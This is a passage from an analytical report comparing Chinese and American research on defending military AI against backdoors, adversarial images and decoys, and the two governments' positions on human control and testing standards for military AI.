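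| Model repair A | 5% attack success | The model still gets 93% of ordinary pictures right |
| Model repair B | 1% attack success | The model now gets only 60% of ordinary pictures right |

The useless data check scores better on accuracy, and the repair that ruins the model scores better on attack success rate. Xie and colleagues describe accuracy and attack success rate only as the main measures, so their framework may well include others that would correct the ranking.

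The researchers conclude that the framework can effectively evaluate different defences, which implies that they tried it on some. The abstract includes no scores, dataset names or mention of a military trial. It also doesn't mention attackers who adapt, and an attack success rate covers only the triggers that the evaluators chose. If each new trigger has a 5% chance of getting past a defence, an enemy who can try 20 of them in private has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works, assuming the attempts are independent. A harder test would let attackers adapt to each defence, as Tramèr and colleagues did with defences against adversarial examples.

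Some closely related Chinese work is public. *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolkit with public code for testing backdoor defences on several kinds of data. Co-authors Tian Xie and Ping Yi of Shanghai Jiao Tong University appear to have worked on the framework too. Foreign researchers can therefore check part of this work, but they can't see what the PLA unit does with it.

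The rest of RAND's evidence on cyber weaknesses is fairly thin. Wang and colleagues cite four articles on this point, including the one by Kang and Li and the one by Xie and colleagues. Judging by their titles, the other two are about using AI for cyber defence, since one covers the analysis of user behaviour and the other reviews software that detects malicious code. They may still cover weaknesses in the defensive AI itself, because attackers will try to write code that a machine-learning malware detector mistakes for harmless software.

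### Jamming, decoys and manipulated pictures

Some of the newer defensive research continues work on jamming that began long before engineers worried about neural networks. The RAND survey's bibliography for 2025 includes a small neural network that identifies interference, a method for detecting false satellite navigation signals, and a review of AI that chooses responses to jamming. Adversarial examples are a different problem because they exploit what a particular model has learned, so the model can misclassify even a sharp image.

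*Application progress of artificial intelligence in military confrontation* (Zhang Zhimin, Shi Feifei et al., 2020), a Chinese civilian review, describes three defences against manipulated images. Engineers can add a layer of random noise to a network, train a second version of the network on the probabilities the first one outputs (distillation), or train a network with randomly varying parameters on examples of attacks. Adding noise gives a mathematical guarantee against small changes to the image. The review praises distillation, but that method has no such guarantee, and the American researchers Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had already defeated it with stronger attacks by 2017.

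Zhang Zhimin and colleagues also propose that a person decide whenever the machine determines that it can't handle a situation alone. The machine stores the person's answer for next time. This should work for situations the machine recognizes as unfamiliar, but it could fail against a good adversarial example, because a deceived model often has high confidence in its wrong answer and wouldn't refer the case to a person. Storing answers adds another risk, because if an enemy fools the person once, the machine stores the mistake and may reuse it.

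PLA writers have also considered the commanders who use AI. In April 2025, according to Defense One, *PLA Daily* warned that commanders could become dependent on technology and amplify biases in the training data. It recommended adding deception to simulations and holding war games in which officers practise spotting bad advice and overruling it. Later commentary recommended that instructors see when officers override a wrong algorithm, explain why, and count how often officers reject good advice.

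In one exercise at the Zhurihe training grounds, a Red Force set out dummy guns and what its commander called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of real units and troops. The opposing Blue Force's sensors and AI-assisted targeting identified the decoys as real. Blue fired at them, revealed its own positions, and had lost more than half of its fire units by the time the exercise stopped. Both forces were Chinese, so the ruse also tested Chinese AI, which failed. However, this explanation comes from the winning commander, and it is unclear how much of the blame belongs to the software and how much to its operators.

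In more routine training in August 2023, an air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills, and the pilots had to tell them apart. A 2024 study proposed a way for uncrewed submarines to recognise and ignore acoustic decoys. Both the drills and the study deal with reliability in combat rather than protecting civilians.

Published error rates for these defences on military data seem to be rare. None of the accounts of the drills or studies includes figures like those Fremont and colleagues published for TaxiNet, or describes a test against an attacker who had studied the defence. Some results may be secret, for the same reason that the DoD may never release detailed findings from SABER.

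### How the work compares with American programmes

Chinese and American researchers have similar aims. The closest American counterpart to the work of Xie and colleagues is TrojAI, a backdoor-detection programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. GARD and SABER cover other kinds of attack.

Outsiders know of no Chinese programme comparable to these. One may exist without their knowledge, because the PLA can assign secret work to its own universities and to state-owned firms, while DARPA has to advertise to attract outside bidders. The Central Military Commission also has a Science and Technology Commission that foreign analysts often liken to DARPA. The work that outsiders can see has more ordinary funding. Xie and colleagues, for example, list a grant from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a civilian body. The purchasing requests that Probasco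 and colleagues collected are unlikely to reveal a long research programme, since many are for short, small projects.

The DoD is ahead in public tools and written rules for attacking its own models, but the PLA may be ahead in training its troops against deception. Defense One warns of a growing "deception gap" and urges American units to include real and fake targets in every major exercise, which suggests that they don't always do so now. However, much of what outsiders know about Chinese exercises comes from official media, which have little reason to report the ones that went badly.

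Some of the AI that Chinese researchers want to protect may not be in service yet. In PLA publications, Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up decisions or coordinate several machines. Building in defences now would be easier than adding them after fielding. But there is also pressure to move quickly. In August 2025, China's State Council called for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to spread throughout society. The RAND team cites a security flaw in the AI web browser of the American company Perplexity as a warning against uncritical adoption. The team is unsure how far China will balance speed with fixing such weaknesses.

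## Have China and the United States agreed on any common standard for military AI?

China and the United States have no common standard for testing military AI. Their governments share a short statement about nuclear weapons and, since September 2026, a plan for a channel to report AI incidents. In unofficial talks, scholars from both countries have compared definitions and helped write a list of testing practices, but there is no sign that either government has adopted the results.

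### What China asks of other countries

China's main official text is the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), which it submitted that December to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that bans or restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In it, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks all countries to keep improving the "security, reliability and manageability" of AI and their ability to assess it. The ministry says weapons "must be under human control" and countries must make efforts "to ensure human suspension at any time". It also asks them to reduce collateral casualties and to prevent miscalculation and escalation. China's diplomats discuss civilians and escalation much more directly than the engineers whose journals the RAND team studied.

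China went into more detail in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which proposes banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

- It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes or controls it at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
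- It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

The paper suggests a treaty against weapons with all five features, which would be a very narrow ban. A drone that hunts vehicles on its own and that nobody can recall would escape the ban if its software never changed after launch, because it would lack the fifth feature. It wouldn't be acceptable either, because people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. The paper leaves the status of such a drone open.

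Under Directive 3000.09, senior American officials could approve the same drone if its designers had made sure it would finish its attack within the intended time and area. China's description of an acceptable weapon is stricter on this point than the American rule, but it is part of a proposal, and China adds that countries should choose their own specific measures.

China came closest to proposing a testing standard in April 2025, when its submission to the UN, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), called for a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". The submission does not list any levels, tests or pass marks.

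Translation makes these texts harder to compare. The Chinese version of the 2022 paper, which CISS quotes in its glossary, calls for weapons that are 安全、可靠、可控, which the official English translates as "secure, reliable, manageable". The English version of the 2025 submission uses "secure, reliable, and controllable" in one paragraph and "safety, reliability, and controllability" in another, probably for the same Chinese words. Someone reading only the English could mistake these differences for changes in China's position.

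### The American declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States launched its own text in February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. States that endorse the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* accept that military AI must be accountable, including through its use "within a responsible human chain of command and control". This differs from China's demand, because a missile that nobody can recall may still have a responsible chain of command behind it.

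The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) is not legally binding. Its summary in AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists "rigorous testing" along with oversight, safeguards, clear system functions and staff training. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, counted 47 endorsing states in November 2023. The number later reached 53, according to TheBlaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*, but China, Russia and India were not among them.

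The endorsing states held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, but Just Security describes this work in the past tense and contrasts it with the current American position. There is no public sign that the Trump administration has withdrawn from the declaration.

The two governments have also moved away from the REAIM summits. Both endorsed the outcome document in The Hague. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the document and China did not. Neither endorsed the document from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, identifies it as the first that neither country endorsed.

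The A Coruña Declaration was a non-binding list of 20 points. They included human oversight of weapons, clear command chains, risk assessments and training, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). Of the 85 countries present, 35 initially endorsed it, according to CFR's *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation*. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs now lists 45 endorsing countries on its page *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

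China did not reject human oversight itself. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that China's delegate, Li Chijiang, used the summit to promote "human-centered military artificial intelligence", and China's own papers favour rules made through the UN. The Trump administration is also wary of the UN. Just Security reports that the administration opposed a UN resolution on military AI because it thought the text could lead to a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology and American forces. This objection is to who would make the rules, so it would apply even to a testing rule that the DoD already follows.

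### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The clearest agreement between the two governments on military AI is that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. In Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, a member of an unofficial US–China dialogue, considers the statement a valuable precedent because it shows that rivals can still agree on matters of survival.

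The statement covers the final decision but not the information it is based on. *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, 2025), a paper by two Shanghai scholars on American military AI and strategic stability, argues that the human decision will inevitably depend on the machine's judgement, because commanders in a nuclear crisis have little time and tend to trust machines too much. It cites American research that reportedly cut a decision from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Training data on nuclear crises are also scarce, and an enemy could feed the system false radar signals. This reasoning applies equally to Chinese systems.

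A hypothetical warning system that assesses its data once a minute and raises a false alarm once in ten million assessments would raise one about every 19 years. If a president believed a false alarm and launched, the 2024 statement would not have prevented it, because a human would have made the decision. Showing with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is that low would take about 57 years of operation without a false alarm, so testers would have to rely heavily on simulation.

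The two presidents' statement includes no way to check compliance. Colin Kahl, who ran the Pentagon's policy office under Biden, suggests adding a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and communications.

### The 2026 incident channel

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's two-day summit in Washington in September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), although American officials had earlier announced plans for an incident line. China's foreign ministry then reported that the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House gave a similar account but called the planned talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*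 (Berkowitz, 2026).

The dialogue covers more than weapons. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists hacking, bioweapons and out-of-control AI agents among the shared worries, and military use as a possible flashpoint. Before the leaders' next meeting, due in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models ahead of release and how they make sure that people stay in command.

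Bessent seems to have meant commercial AI, since companies are the ones that release models. Methods for testing commercial models could still matter to both militaries, because the DoD wants new commercial models within 30 days of their release and Chinese military researchers have adapted one of Meta's models.

As the Shenzhen meeting approached, nobody had publicly defined an "incident". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published on 17 November, noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

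A channel also needs a way to make messages believable. If a Chinese patrol drone fired on an American one, Beijing could blame a software fault whether or not the attack was deliberate. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua scholar in the unofficial dialogue, wants crisis channels to include technical checks that distinguish real failures from hostile acts. The drone's test records and logs would help if the PLA had kept them and was willing to share them.

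### Two glossaries

Since October 2019, Tsinghua's CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have run this dialogue between experts from the two countries. They had held 11 rounds by January 2025, according to Brookings (2025). The two teams wrote separate, parallel glossaries and published them in August 2024. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which the American team has extended twice, says that its definitions are not official. CISS's group of 14 included the two professors from the National University of Defense Technology and two scholars who had formerly worked at the PLA's National Defense University.

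Three of their terms show how far apart the two sides can be while using similar words:

| Term | Chinese experts | American experts |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system keeps doing what it should in varied conditions, resists some attacks and has a fallback | The DoD gives AI well-defined uses and tests its safety, security and effectiveness within them throughout its life |
| Controllability | People can guide, supervise, suspend or end what the system does, and remain responsible | People can understand, regulate and manage how the system decides and what it produces |
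| Meaningful human control | A person gives the final confirmation at key points, such as before a strike | Operators decide knowingly, know enough to judge lawfulness, and have training and a tested weapon |

The definitions can lead to opposite verdicts on the same system. Suppose the invented target recogniser finds 95% of military vehicles by day but only 40% at night. If the DoD permits and tests it only for daytime use, it can meet the American definition of reliability. It fits the Chinese definition less well because that definition refers to varied conditions. The American definition requires testing but no particular score, while the Chinese one describes a good system but does not require testing.

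If China and the United States both promised to keep military AI "controllable", they could be promising different things. In the Chinese sense, a drone with an opaque neural network and a dependable stop switch is controllable. American usage includes understanding the system, so the drone would not qualify. The Americans cover the stop switch under a separate term, governability.

The Chinese experts note that meaningful human control is a scholarly concept, not an official military term. Their term, 有目的的人类控制, roughly means "purposeful human control". A ship's automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles would not meet their definition, because nobody has time to confirm each shot. It could meet the American definition if the captain switched it on knowing what it would fire at.

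In the Chinese entry on confirming targets, the AI system checks that a target is lawful under the law of war and the rules of engagement. The American entry on target validation includes a similar legal check but does not assign it to AI. A Chinese operator might still approve each strike, but might have no time to review the AI system's legal judgement first.

The Chinese and American approaches are most alike in testing AI systems over time. The Chinese life cycle runs from design through verification and validation to deployment, monitoring and renewed evaluation. The American one also continues after deployment, with repeated training and updates.

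### Model practices for testing

Another unofficial group, made up of American, Indian, European and Chinese experts, wrote something closer to a standard. They finished *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* in December 2024 after nearly two years of discussion. CNAS's summary lists 22 practices but no individual authors. Earlier meetings included academics and former officials, some of them from the military. An unsigned text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), has fuller wording.

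The practices cover much the same ground as the American test manual, and go beyond it in places:

- Testers should use data as close as possible to operating conditions.
- They should check that a system's use can comply with the law of war.
- They should look for catastrophic errors, especially in strategic command systems.
- Errors by generative AI in critical systems should stay within "negligible limits", which testers must specify.

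The public record shows how far each military follows some of the other practices:

| Practice | DoD | PLA |
|---|---|---|
| Retest when conditions change | Programmes must decide in advance what triggers new tests | Units assess equipment in service, but any rule on retrained models is unknown |
| Give generative AI special attention | The AI test manual excludes it | A voluntary 2025 standard covers it, with no sign that the PLA requires it |
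| Publish the approach to testing | Manuals and guidebooks are public | The full 2022 testing regulation does not appear to be public |
| Be cautious until states have more experience | Hegseth considers moving too slowly the greater risk | Diplomats warn against "premature use"; PLA practice is unknown |

The DoD does better than the PLA on publication, but its leaders openly reject the last practice. Chinese experts took part, which shows that people from both countries could accept the same list. Their participation is weak evidence about what PLA testers do, because academics and former officials cannot commit any unit to the list.

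### Standards or diplomacy?

Sceptics see such texts mainly as diplomacy. *Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, argues that Beijing used the 2021 paper to present itself as a responsible international player. Stokes (2024) told a US congressional commission in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* that Chinese policy on lethal autonomous weapons is ambiguous and leaves room to field them. The ban on weapons with all five features fits that suspicion, because it would restrict China very little. The American declaration had diplomatic uses too. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) links competition with China to both Biden's attempt at global leadership and Trump's more isolationist approach.

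Supporters reply that unofficial talks are useful even when they are not binding. In *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (Vincent, 2024), Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, described their purpose as "open and candid discussions" between countries that might not be able to hold them officially. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, highlights the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue as good practice in building confidence.

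Some diplomatic language has reached Chinese experts. CISS cites the foreign ministry's 2021 paper among its sources for controllability. But the 2025 testability standard uses "controllability" only to mean control over test conditions, so the diplomatic meaning had not replaced the engineering one.

Checking what either military does is much harder than agreeing on wording. Ding and Jiang note that military AI can hide in ordinary computing equipment and change quickly, and that inspectors might not understand a model even with full access to it. Kahl adds that it is extremely difficult to tell from outside whether a drone contains AI, and that showing enough to reassure a rival could expose weaknesses. Even a good demonstration would soon go out of date, because a drone could obey every stop order in front of inspectors and its owner could install new software overnight.

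Sun Chenghao argues that human control has to be "demonstrable", because the person nominally in charge often has little chance to intervene. Kahl suggests that the two countries exchange testing principles and documented procedures, but not code. He also proposes advance notice of exercises with AI-enabled forces, followed by reports on the safety lessons. These could include how often crews overruled their software and whether the crews were right, although each military would choose which exercises to report.
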